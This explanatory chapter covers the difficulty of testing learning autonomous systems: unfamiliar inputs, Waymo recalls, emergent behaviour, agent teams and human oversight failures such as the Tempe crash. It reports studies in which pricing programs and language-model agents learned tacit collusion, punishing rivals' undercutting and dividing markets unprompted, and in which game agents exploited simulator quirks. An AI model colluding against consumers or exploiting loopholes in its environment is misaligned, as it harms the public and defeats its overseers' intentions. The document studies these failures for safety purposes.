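### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A machine that can't handle every situation might still detect when an input is unlike its training data, and then slow down or ask for help. The simplest detector flags a picture as unfamiliar when the network gives no label a high probability. Other detectors measure how far the network's internal values are from those the training pictures produced.

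In *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), Zhang, Yang and colleagues compared many of these detectors on the same networks. They used a network trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, and showed it pictures from other categories. They scored each detector by how often it rated a random unfamiliar picture as stranger than a random familiar one, so random guessing would score 50%.

| Detector | Unfamiliar pictures that look quite different | Unfamiliar pictures that look similar |
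|---|---|---|
| Network's highest confidence | 85% | 76% |
| ASH, which trims the network's internal values | 96% | 78% |

The better method helped a lot with pictures that looked very different, such as close-ups of textures, but hardly at all with similar ones, where more than one comparison in five came out the wrong way round even with ASH. The similar cases probably matter more to the delivery robot, which is unlikely to meet a close-up of a texture but may well meet a new type of electric scooter.

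False alarms are also a problem because unfamiliar inputs are rare. Suppose one scene in 1,000 is unfamiliar, and a detector catches 95% of unfamiliar scenes but wrongly flags 5% of familiar ones. Of every 1,000 scenes, it will flag about 50 familiar ones and one unfamiliar one, so a delivery robot that stopped for every alarm would complete very few deliveries.

The machine must also respond sensibly to a correct alarm. Leahy and colleagues give the example of a monitor that detects when a vehicle no longer slows as quickly as it should. The monitor can't determine whether the vehicle should brake earlier in future, avoid hazardous roads or stop altogether. They add that detectors of unfamiliar inputs aren't designed to recognise when the machine's whole model of its surroundings has become wrong. For example, each picture of a person at the kerb may look familiar even after people in the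 neighbourhood have changed their habits.

### Prediction sets and their guarantee

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed from the late 1990s, gives a list of possible labels instead of a single one. The list contains the correct label with a probability that the engineers choose, however poor the network is. For 90%, one version works like this:

1. Engineers collect 99 labelled pictures that the network did not train on.
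2. For each picture, they calculate a score, which is 1 minus the probability that the network gave to the correct label. A high score means a bad answer.
3. They sort the scores and take the 90th smallest as a threshold.
4. For a new picture, they list every label whose score would be at or below the threshold.

The guarantee assumes that the new picture comes from the same source as the other 99. The new picture's score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places when the scores are ranked, so it has at least a 90% chance of being at or below the threshold. If it is, the correct label is on the list. A clear picture might produce the list "person", and a blurred one "person, lamp post". The robot could then brake whenever "person" is on the list.

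The argument holds only if the old and new pictures are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them would not change the probabilities. Distribution shift breaks this assumption. The guarantee also covers only the average across cases. If the lists include the right label 91% of the time in dry weather and 41% of the time in heavy rain, the average is 90% when heavy rain makes up 2% of cases. In the stormy week, when heavy rain makes up 70% of cases, the average falls to 56%.

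Engineers who know how the mix has changed can correct for it by giving some of the 99 pictures more weight. Gibbs and Candès, in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021), found a method that doesn't require this knowledge. It adjusts the permitted error rate after every prediction:

new rate = old rate + γ × (target rate − miss)

Here "miss" is 1 if the list left out the correct label and 0 otherwise, and γ sets the size of the steps. With a target of 10% and γ of 0.01, a miss lowers the permitted rate by 0.9 percentage points, which makes later lists longer, and a success raises it by 0.1 points. In the long run, the share of misses approaches 10% even if the environment keeps changing. But the method needs the correct label after each prediction, and the misses may all occur at the start of a storm.

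### Why most machines learn only between releases

The adaptive method changes one number and leaves the network's weights fixed. Most makers of deployed systems similarly freeze the weights and retrain only between releases.

Besides keeping test results valid for the system in use, freezing makes every copy the same, so engineers can replay a failure, find its cause and correct the whole fleet at once. It also avoids catastrophic forgetting, in which a network that trains on new examples loses skills it learned earlier. A delivery robot that learned to handle snow over the winter might become worse at noticing cyclists in summer.

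In return, makers gave up much of the adaptability that, in the 2015 strategy, was meant to make machines less brittle. A frozen machine and all its copies can repeat the same mistake every day until the next release. The environment can also still change after the machine is frozen.

A system with frozen weights can still adapt in some ways. The four-legged robot in *RMA* adjusted to sand with fixed weights because its inputs included a record of its recent movements. Large language models similarly change their answers according to what appeared earlier in a conversation. But this brings back a problem the working group had described, because the system's behaviour now depends on its history, and testers can't try every possible history.

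Systems still learn in service mainly where mistakes do little harm. Companies that choose adverts or recommend videos often update their models continually from users' clicks, and a bad recommendation rarely hurts anyone. In physical machines, researchers usually restrict what can change. *Neural-Fly* (O'Connell, Shi and colleagues, 2022) trained a network on 12 minutes of drone flights in different winds and then froze it. In flight, the drone adjusted only a small set of numbers that combine the network's outputs, and it followed its path accurately in winds of up to 12.1 metres per second.

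Researchers are still working on changing the weights themselves. In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), Zweiger, Pari and colleagues had a language model write its own training notes about a passage and then train on them. Without seeing the passage again, the model answered 47.0% of questions about it correctly, compared with 33.5% after training on the passage alone. But as the model trained on notes about more passages, it got worse at answering questions about earlier ones.

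The Pentagon has paid for work on both parts of the problem. DARPA's Lifelong Learning Machines programme, announced in 2017, funded research on systems that keep learning without forgetting. Its SAIL-ON programme, announced in 2019, dealt with novelty. Evaluators changed the rules of an environment, such as a game of Monopoly, without warning, and the system had to notice the change and adapt. Using games let evaluators measure how quickly systems recovered, but a game can change in far fewer ways than a battlefield can.

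Neither programme appears to have led to a weapon that retrains itself in combat. Steven Rogers, a senior scientist at the Air Force Research Laboratory, said in Defense Daily's *AFRL Scientist* that getting groups of military machines to learn from experience and adapt remains a significant challenge. He also wants the machines to pass on what they have learned to one another, which he calls "culture". From a tester's point of view, such sharing would speed the spread of wrong lessons as much as useful ones.

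### School buses, floods and closed freeways

Driverless taxis show how freezing and restricted domains work in practice. Waymo's cars crash much less often than human drivers overall, but in 2025 and 2026 they repeatedly mishandled a few uncommon situations.

#### Stopped school buses

In autumn 2025 Waymo's cars began to pass school buses that had stopped with their red lights flashing. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, traces the fault to a software release dated 20 August. The cars already had a feature that kept them from holding up buses, and the release changed how they predicted what other road users would do. As a result, a car that had correctly stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way and drove on.

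Waymo detected the first known case through its monitoring on 22 September and finished installing a fix on all affected cars on 17 November. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions. In December it formally recalled 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the new software.

The problem continued. On 12 January 2026 an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from US accident investigators, the assistant answered "No" and the car drove past. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. Stopping and asking a human is the recommended way to handle such uncertainty, but in this case the human's answer was wrong.

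In November 2026 the regulator opened an inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the fix was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had installed the fix everywhere. Schools had recorded 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta. *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (St-Pierre, 2026) includes Waymo's reply that it had received no school-bus citation since March. Later changes may have worked, but citations are an imperfect measure, because police don't see every violation.

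#### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove in anyway, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). TTNews' *Waymo Issues Robotaxi Recall After San Antonio Flood Incident* places the incident in San Antonio.

Waymo changed the operational design domain that same day, using weather controls and map changes to keep cars away from faster roads when flooding was likely. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles. Waymo was still working on a permanent remedy when it filed the report in May.

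The restriction didn't cover everything. On 18 November several Waymo cars got stuck on flooded streets in San Francisco and caused traffic jams, and the company suspended service (Campbell, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, 2026). Five days later it stopped all rides in the Bay Area ahead of a forecast storm and unusually high tides. The city had asked people to avoid nonessential travel (ABC News, *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area*, 2026).

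Stopping in advance was a sensible use of an operational design domain. A taxi company can suspend service during a flood, but an ambulance service or an army may need its vehicles most at that time.

#### Closed freeways

Waymo recalled more than 3,800 cars in June 2026 because they might enter closed freeway construction zones at speed, according to *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways* (Dent, 2026). Some had driven past ramp closure signs. The incidents continued, and on 11 November California barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that three cars had entered an active construction closure near Burlingame and another had tried to pass police vehicles that were slowing traffic.

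Waymo then stopped using freeways nationwide and filed two more recalls, covering all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). One concerned closed freeway lanes, for which the company had no final remedy yet. The other followed a collision at an intersection where an officer was directing traffic. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) explains that the car had followed the officer's directions, but then something temporarily blocked the officer from view. Waymo had completed a software update for the intersection problem on 6 November. It reported no collisions or injuries from the freeway closures.

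Engineers had long known about school buses, floods and roadworks, and Waymo had written software for at least some of them. In the flood and the early school-bus cases, the car detected the danger and then chose the wrong action. A detector of unfamiliar inputs might not have helped.

### Whether large pretrained models have narrowed the problem

A model trained on a large part of the internet has met far more kinds of scene than any team of testers could stage. In 2021 Radford, Kim and colleagues at OpenAI introduced CLIP, which learned from 400 million pictures with captions. They compared it with a conventional network trained on ImageNet. Both were right on 76.2% of ordinary ImageNet photographs, but CLIP did much better on unusual pictures:

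| Pictures | Conventional network | CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet photographs | 76.2% | 76.2% |
| Household objects in odd positions and places | 32.6% | 72.3% |
| Sketches | 25.2% | 60.2% |

This is a large improvement, and robots have since benefited similarly. In 2025 the company Physical Intelligence reported that π0.5, a robot model built on a pretrained vision and language model, could clean kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data.

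But CLIP may do well on sketches because it trained on sketches. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues tested this by training versions of CLIP only on natural photographs (*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, 2024). These versions did considerably worse on drawings and other renditions, so a significant part of the original's advantage came from similar pictures in its training data. For an engineer this is still progress, because sketches are no longer unfamiliar to the model. But it may still fail on something absent from the internet, such as a new weapon or a new scooter design.

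Large models also make it harder to test how a system handles unfamiliar conditions. If nobody knows exactly what is in the training data, testers can't be sure that any condition they choose is new to the model. A good result may reflect memory of similar cases, which would make it weak evidence of how the model would perform in new ones.

Waymo's record suggests that broad training is not enough. The company said in December 2025 that a large foundation model was at the core of its driving system, yet its cars were still entering construction zones and flooded streets eleven months later. Outsiders can't tell which part of the software made each decision, so this isn't a clean test of pretrained models, but it fits the view in *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, published in June 2026, that the assurance of autonomous systems "remains unresolved". Pretrained models have made machines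 much more likely to recognise an unusual scene, but the car in San Antonio recognised floodwater and still drove into it.

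## Emergent behaviour

Engineers could have found the flood and school-bus faults by testing a single car. The third problem covers failures that appear only when several machines, or several parts of one machine, affect each other. Military testers already listed "undesirable emergent behavior" among their main difficulties at the 2009 workshop that Ferreira and colleagues describe.

### What the word covers

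Researchers use "emergent" for at least three things. One is interaction inside a single system, as when the X-15's pitch controller used up all the tail movement that its roll controller needed. Another is interaction among separate systems. In 2024, for example, Waymo's cars kept people in San Francisco awake by honking at each other in a car park, because each car honked when another reversed too close to it. The Department of Defense meant these two kinds of interaction in the 2015 strategy.

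The third meaning comes from machine learning. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues called an ability emergent if small models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extrapolating from the small ones would not predict it. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring method often creates the apparent jump. For example, if a model must get all five digits of a sum right, and its accuracy on each digit rises from 50% to 80% to 95%, its score on whole sums rises from 3% to 33% to 77%. Either way, testers can study such an ability in a single model, which they cannot do with the first two kinds of emergence.

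Behaviour can usefully be called emergent if it arises from interactions among a system's parts and nobody specified it in any of them. A traffic jam is emergent in this sense even if everyone expects it. A common complaint is that "emergent" may just mean that nobody saw the behaviour coming. *Requirements of an Integrated Formal Method for Intelligent Swarms*, by Hinchey, Rash and colleagues, comes close to that meaning when it describes emergent behaviour as behaviour that "was not foreseen" without extraordinary design and verification measures. That definition is less useful because a fault stops being emergent as soon as a more careful engineer predicts it.

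The difference matters because the Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons required testers to analyse "unanticipated emergent behavior". In *AI, Robots, and Swarms*, a study for the US Navy's research centre CNA, Ilachinski (2017) quotes this requirement and says that existing test practices could not meet it. He considered such behaviour "a virtual certainty" in sufficiently complex systems.

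Harel and colleagues explain part of the difficulty with an imagined delivery vehicle that repeats its route so precisely that its wheels wear out the grass. A person watching would notice, but an automated test for collisions and late deliveries would pass the vehicle. They think a program can't detect unexpected behaviour unless someone first specifies what counts as unexpected.

### Two booksellers

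Two fixed rules are enough to produce emergent behaviour. In April 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen reported in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* that Amazon was listing two new copies of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print book about fruit flies, for at least $1,730,045.91. The Register (2011) quotes the rules he worked out. Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook set its price at 1.270589 times profnath's.

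Each rule made some commercial sense. Profnath wanted to be slightly cheaper, and bordeebook may have planned to buy profnath's copy and resell it if anyone ordered. But each full round multiplied both prices by:

0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.268

After ten rounds the prices were almost 11 times as high, and on 18 April bordeebook's price reached $23,698,655.93. Black Gate's *Why Amazon Lists Books For Over $20 Million* reports that someone at profnath then noticed and cut its price to $106.23, and bordeebook's program followed with $134.97. If nobody had changed the rules, the price would have passed $23 million again in 51 days.

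Either program would have settled immediately on a reasonable price if tested against a rival whose price was fixed. The fault was in the product of the two multipliers, since prices grow without limit if it is above 1 and shrink towards zero if it is below 1. Anyone who knew both multipliers could have predicted the result, but each seller knew only its own. Either seller could have stopped the spiral by setting a maximum price, without knowing anything about the other's program.

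### Programs that learn to keep prices high

Learning removes the fixed multipliers that made the booksellers' case easy to analyse. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated two firms whose programs learned to set prices by trial and error. In each period, both programs chose one of 15 prices at the same time. Each remembered only the two prices from the previous period, so it could be in 225 situations. It kept a table with a value for each price in each situation, 3,375 values in all, and updated one of them after every sale period:

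new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × (profit + δ × best value in the next situation)

Here α sets how fast the program learns, and δ, usually 0.95, sets how much weight it gives future profit. If the old value is 10, the profit is 1, the best value in the next situation is 12, α is 0.15 and δ is 0.95, the new value is 10.36. The programs chose prices at random at first, then increasingly chose the price with the highest value.

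Across a wide range of settings, the programs' profits averaged between 70% and 90% on a scale where 0% is the profit that two competing firms would make and 100% is what they would make by acting as a monopoly. The programs never exchanged messages, and nobody had told them to cooperate.

High prices could mean that the programs had learned badly, so Calvano and colleagues looked at how they kept prices up. When one program cut its price, the other did too, and both then gradually returned to the old level, so undercutting didn't pay. When the researchers reduced δ to 0.35, so that the programs gave less weight to future profits, the figure fell to 16%. It was also low for programs with no memory, which can't punish a rival for cutting its price. Since rounding prices up to the nearest permitted level could alone produce about 12%, little or no collusion remained.

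This is harder for a tester to catch than the booksellers' case. Neither program contains a rule about cooperating, and each does what its owner asked, which is to raise profits. A tester who reads the code before the programs have interacted will find nothing wrong.

The main objection is that no firm would wait for this to happen. At a typical setting, the programs needed 850,000 periods to settle, which is over 2,300 years at one price a day, or about 590 days at one a minute. Calvano and colleagues acknowledge that speed is an open issue, but say prices begin to rise much earlier. *Artificial Collusion* adds that rival firms have to start the same algorithm at the same moment with the same settings, even though the first alternative pricing rule tried outperforms that algorithm. Such close coordination would suggest that the firms had already agreed to form a cartel.

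That is a strong objection to treating the experiment as a forecast about real markets, but it does not refute the narrower finding that independent learners can arrive at a joint strategy. There is also some evidence from real markets. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024), a study of German petrol stations by Assad, Clark and colleagues, found that where two stations competed, margins rose if both appeared to have adopted pricing software but not if only one had. The researchers had to infer adoption from changes in how the stations set prices.

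Language models weaken the objection about speed because they don't start from random prices. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had GPT-4 and similar models set prices. Within 300 periods, prices rose above the competitive level, and apparently harmless changes to the wording of the instructions affected how much they rose. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) notes that Fish et al. claim to be the first to test this by experiment. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes a related 2024 result in which firms run by language models, each selling several products, divided the market among themselves without communicating.

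The objection about identical programs is better supported. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) tested language-model sellers that differed from each other. Prices were 22% above the competitive level with identical sellers, but only 10% above it when some sellers were less patient than others, because impatient sellers give more weight to the immediate gain from undercutting than to later losses. This is somewhat reassuring for regulators, but only while firms buy their pricing agents from different suppliers and set them up differently.

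### NASA's attempt to prove what a swarm would do

In the early 2000s NASA considered sending about 1,000 spacecraft, each weighing around a kilogram, to explore the asteroid belt. About 80% would be workers with one instrument each. Leaders would choose which asteroids to study, and messengers would relay communications. The craft would be too far from Earth for anyone to correct a fault quickly, so NASA wanted mathematical evidence about the swarm before launch.

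*Properties of a Formal Method for Prediction of Emergent Behaviors* (Rouff, Hinchey and colleagues) compared four mathematical languages by using each to describe part of the mission. One was good at finding race conditions, which are faults that occur only when messages arrive in a particular order. Two others could track goals or support logical proofs but were little help in predicting what a group would do.

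The most promising method, WSCCS, gives each action a weight that determines how often a craft chooses it. From these weights, the researchers calculated that a leader would eventually spend a third of its time communicating, a third reasoning and a third processing data. But in the same study, they also did a calculation for a swarm of leaders and found that the leaders would communicate and reason much more often than they processed data. Both results depended on weights that the researchers had picked themselves.

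The method also failed to scale. Each leader had 14 possible actions, so two leaders had 196 combinations at each step and ten had about 289 billion. Rouff and colleagues found no effective tools for working out the emergent behaviour of more than two craft, but the mission needed 1,000. Proving properties of each craft separately would have helped only if someone could state what each craft might assume about the others, and those assumptions would change as the craft learned.

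Hinchey and colleagues later concluded that combining the four languages could "specify and even predict" the swarm's behaviour. Their evidence was a set of sample descriptions of a leader, and it included no prediction that had been checked against a swarm. They ran out of time and money before they could fully merge the languages, and NASA never flew the mission.

### Robot teams and large swarms

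Reliability engineers had a simpler method for teams of robots, which was to calculate the chance that enough of them would survive. If a mission needs at least four of six robots, each has a 90% chance of surviving, and they fail independently, the mission has a 98.4% chance of having enough. But this calculation doesn't account for two working robots blocking each other in a doorway. Giampapa (2014) made a similar criticism in *Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Multi-Robot Systems*, arguing that existing reliability methods failed to predict the behaviour that matters to a mission. His group at Carnegie Mellon tried to feed reliability estimates for individual robots into a probabilistic model checker, using simplified models to keep the number of states manageable.

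Meanwhile, the Pentagon built and flew large swarms. In October 2016, three fighter jets released 103 small Perdix drones over California, which flew in formation without a leader. In a DARPA exercise in November 2021, one operator directed 130 real and 30 simulated vehicles. These trials proved that large swarms can work, but they give little idea of how often one would fail. A flight of 103 drones is one test of a swarm, and by the formula for failure-free tests, one success gives 95% confidence only that the swarm's failure rate is below 95%.

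Simulations predicted real behaviour better when engineers modelled the imperfections of real machines. In *Optimized Flocking of Autonomous Drones in Confined Environments* (2018), Vásárhelyi, Virágh and colleagues included communication delays, limited acceleration and sensor errors in their simulator. They used an evolutionary search to tune the drones' rules, then flew 30 drones outdoors. The real flock stayed together and avoided collisions, as the simulated flock had. This is probably the best example of successful prediction here, but every drone ran the same fixed rules, which the researchers had written.

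Simulations of learning agents can reveal behaviour that nobody thought to look for. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI trained teams to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world with movable boxes and ramps. Over hundreds of millions of games, hiders learned to build shelters, seekers learned to climb in with ramps, and hiders then learned to lock the ramps away. Seekers then surprised the researchers by standing on a box and "surfing" it over the walls. Surfing was possible only because of how the simulator handled movement, so such a simulation may predict behaviour that can't happen in reality and miss behaviour that can.

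### San Francisco's power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo's driverless taxis stopped at junctions across the city, some with their hazard lights flashing, and added to the traffic jams.

In a statement three days later, Waymo said its cars are designed to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and that they had crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that day. Sometimes, though, a car sends a remote worker a request to confirm that it is safe to go. The power cut caused a sudden increase in these requests, and the backlog left some cars waiting in the road. Waymo suspended the service, had its cars pull over and brought them back to its depots in groups.

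The company said it paused as officials were urging residents to stay off the streets. Mayor Daniel Lurie said he had called Waymo's chief executive to ask for the cars to be removed, and that the company needed to be more proactive. The two accounts can both be true, but the mayor's suggests that the fleet had no adequate automatic response to a citywide failure.

A small change in each car can stop most of a fleet. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a fleet has 1,000 cars and its remote staff can answer 600 requests an hour. On a normal day each car asks for help once every two hours, which makes 500 requests an hour, and the staff keep up. In a power cut, each moving car asks twice an hour. The queue grows until only 300 cars are still moving, because together they make 600 requests an hour, as many as the staff can answer. The other 700 cars are stuck, each waiting about 70 minutes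 for an answer.

Testing one car at one dark traffic light would not have revealed this problem. The car would have stopped, sent a request, received an answer within seconds and driven on. Stopping is a sensible backup when one car has trouble, but not when hundreds have the same trouble at once. None of this required learning. The cars interacted through a shared queue, and the power cut affected them all together.

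The confirmation requests worked as a precaution when Waymo's fleet was small but became a hazard as it grew. The company said it had introduced them early in its deployment and was now adjusting them to its larger fleet. It gave its cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively, which should reduce the number of requests. It also promised to revise its emergency plans with the city.

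### Groups of language-model agents

Companies now use teams of language-model agents that divide up a job and pass each other their results. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), Kim, Gu and colleagues compared single agents with four kinds of team in 180 configurations. On a financial task that agents could split into separate parts, a team with a central coordinator did 80.9% better than a single agent. On a planning task in which each step depended on the last, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent.

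Agents that worked independently, with nobody checking their results, amplified errors 17.2 times compared with a single agent, while central coordination reduced this to 4.4 times. The researchers could pick the best arrangement in 87% of new configurations, using measurable features of the task and the team. This is progress in prediction, but their formula explained only about half of the variation in team performance, and it does not predict which harmful behaviour might appear.

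Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli found a clearer case of emergence in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2025). They put agents in groups, typically of 24, and repeatedly paired them at random. Each agent in a pair chose a name from a short list, and both gained points if the names matched. Agents could remember only their own recent games, yet whole groups settled on a single name. Groups also favoured particular names even when individual agents, tested alone, had no preference, so testing each agent for bias would have missed the group's bias. Small numbers of agents that always used another name could sometimes convert the rest.

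In other cases, an individual agent's flaw is easy to find but its effects on the group are not. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) simulated a market in which customers' agents bought from businesses' agents. The buyers tended to accept the first offer, so speed gave sellers 10 to 30 times as much advantage as quality did. Testing one buyer could reveal this habit, but finding out whether sellers then stop competing on quality would require testing the whole market.

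### Limits, staged release and monitoring

Engineers can limit interactions that they can't predict. Stock exchanges have the longest experience with this. On 6 May 2010, trading programs helped drive American share prices down by several percent within minutes. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange's system automatically paused trading in an important futures contract for five seconds, and the price then stabilised and began to recover. The system could do this before anyone understood the crash. But this method is unsuitable where waiting is itself harmful, as it was for taxis in the middle of a junction.

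Telling agents to behave seems to restrain them less than enforcing rules does. *Institutional AI* compared two remedies for collusion between firms run by language models. A written ban in the models' instructions had no reliable effect. A separate program that enforced public rules with penalties cut the share of runs with severe collusion from 50% to 5.6%. However, this program worked in a simulated market whose designers could see every decision, and a real regulator would see much less.

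Makers can also release machines in stages, starting with a small fleet. This catches problems that grow gradually with fleet size, but not those that appear only above a certain size. In the invented taxi example, a fleet of 300 cars would have got through the power cut with no lasting queue. The maker would have had good evidence that 300 cars were safe, but would have been wrong to assume the same of 1,000. The maker also learns nothing about power cuts from a staged release if none happens during the early stages, so it has to simulate one at the size of the planned fleet.

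The remaining option is to monitor the whole fleet while it operates. *Transforming the Testing and Evaluation of Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) argues that as more agents work together, expecting a test to give the same result twice becomes unrealistic. It proposes that every machine record its messages, position and internal status in a shared log, with all the machines agreeing on the order of events. Investigators could then reconstruct which action caused which, and software could look for anomalies during operation. The log would help most with faults that depend on timing, but the machines' owners would have to share data, and rival firms have good reasons not to.

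No general method exists for testing emergent behaviour, and one is unlikely while the machines involved belong to different owners and keep changing. The booksellers' behaviour could be calculated from two known rules, and the drones' could be simulated because one group had written all the software. The makers of a delivery robot can't inspect the programs of other companies' robots on the same pavement, or test their next updates. They can still test their own robot against a wide range of simulated partners, rehearse failures that hit the whole fleet at once, and set limits that hold whatever the other machines do.

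## Human-machine interaction

The fourth problem is that designers have long relied on a person to handle whatever a machine can't, and this person may not be able to. During San Francisco's power cut, for example, Waymo's cars stood still because they were waiting for people to respond. Psychologists had warned of this problem decades before the 2015 strategy, at a time when few of the machines could learn.

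### What automation leaves to people

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, wrote mainly about the operators of industrial plants. She pointed out that designers automate whatever they know how to automate and leave the operator "an arbitrary collection of tasks". The operator's main tasks are to watch the machine and take over when it fails.

Operators need practice to take over from an automated system. A skilled operator moves a plant to a new setting with a few smooth adjustments, but someone who has spent months watching screens may overshoot and have to correct. Operators also need to know what the plant has been doing. People who ran plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for this, but an operator responding to an alarm has no time to do so. Something unusual has probably gone wrong by then, so the operator needs more skill than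 normal, despite having lost some through lack of practice.

Monitoring an automatic system is also difficult. Bainbridge cited experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention on a nearly unchanging display for more than about half an hour. Making operators write down readings doesn't solve this, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. An automatic controller can also hide a growing fault by correcting for it, much as the X-15's controller hid a familiar sign of falling speed.

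Bainbridge suggested a period of manual control in each shift, or practice on simulators, though simulators cannot reproduce unknown faults. She thought the most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in operator training, because their operators rarely have to step in.

Parasuraman and Riley's *Humans and Automation* (1997) calls relying too much on a machine "misuse" and neglecting one that would have helped "disuse". Operators also sometimes think a machine is in one state when it is in another, which is called mode confusion. In 1995 the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* ran aground off Massachusetts after its satellite receiver lost its antenna connection and switched to estimating the ship's position from speed and heading. The officers kept trusting the displayed position for about 34 hours, by which time the ship was about 17 miles off course.

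Disuse can be just as harmful. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes research in which AI predictions failed to improve radiologists' average performance because the radiologists gave them too little weight. One fault can also cause both errors. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, imagine a program that advises air traffic controllers on the order of landings, but in a form that takes too long to understand. A busy controller might follow the advice blindly, or learn to ignore it.

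### What learning adds

The Department of Defense warned in the 2015 strategy that operators would become less able to make up for brittle software. It wanted testers to examine displays, training and the limits of human performance along with the software.

An operator's knowledge of a machine goes out of date as the machine learns. Suppose the delivery robot's detector is always right in clear weather and always wrong in fog, and 6% of scenes are foggy. A remote operator who knows this takes over in fog and gets 90% of those scenes right, so together they are right 99.4% of the time. Retraining then raises the detector's own accuracy from 94% to 97%, but spreads its mistakes evenly across all weather. If the operator still takes over only in fog, their joint accuracy falls to 96.6%. *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) reports experiments showing that more accurate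 updates can hurt a team's performance in this way.

Retraining the operator as well would help, but someone would first have to find out what had changed. An engineer who changes hand-written software can tell operators the new rule, but a neural network has no written rule to pass on. A language model can produce an explanation in plain English, but *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) notes that such explanations may not match the process that produced the answer.

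### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted its own driving system to a Volvo, and an employee sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the report of the US safety board, reconstructs the last seconds:

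| Seconds before impact | What the system did |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detected her; the system classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | Reclassified her as "other", an unknown object, and predicted that she would stay still |
| 4.2 | Reclassified her as a vehicle |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switched several times between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | Reclassified her as a bicycle |
| 1.5 | Reclassified her as "other", partly in the car's path, and planned to steer round her |
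| 1.2 | Reclassified her as a bicycle fully in its path; held back its brakes for one second |
| 0.2 | Sounded an alert and began a plan to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | The operator took the steering wheel, with the car at 39 mph |

Whenever the software changed its label for the woman, it discarded the positions it had already recorded for her. So although she was steadily crossing the road, it kept treating her as a new object that was either standing still or travelling along the next lane. The engineers had also not designed the system to expect people to cross outside a crosswalk.

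They had added the one-second delay because false alarms might make the car brake violently. They expected the operator to take over during that second, but the car didn't alert her when the delay began. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if this could prevent the collision altogether. If the car had braked at the software's limit of 7 m/s² from the start of that second, it would have hit the pedestrian at roughly 18 mph, ignoring the time the brakes take to build up force.

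The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving. She looked down 6 seconds before the impact and up again about 1 second before. The board calculated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to see the woman and start to respond in time to prevent the crash.

Uber had removed other protections. It switched off Volvo's own emergency braking whenever its system was driving, because the two sets of radar could interfere with each other. When Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements with its braking system on, the car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. About five months before the crash, Uber had also cut the number of employees in each car from two to one. Supervisors rarely checked the videos of operators, although in under a year their checks had caught 18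 people breaking the rule against phones. The company had no dedicated safety manager.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and inadequate measures against complacency as contributing factors. The operator chose to watch a show, which was more than a lapse of vigilance, but Uber relied on her attention as if it didn't depend on how well the car drove. She had completed that route 73 times with the system driving. The NTSB cites research showing that people are worse at noticing failures in machines that seldom fail, so she was likely to become a less reliable backup as the car improved.

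### Calibrated trust

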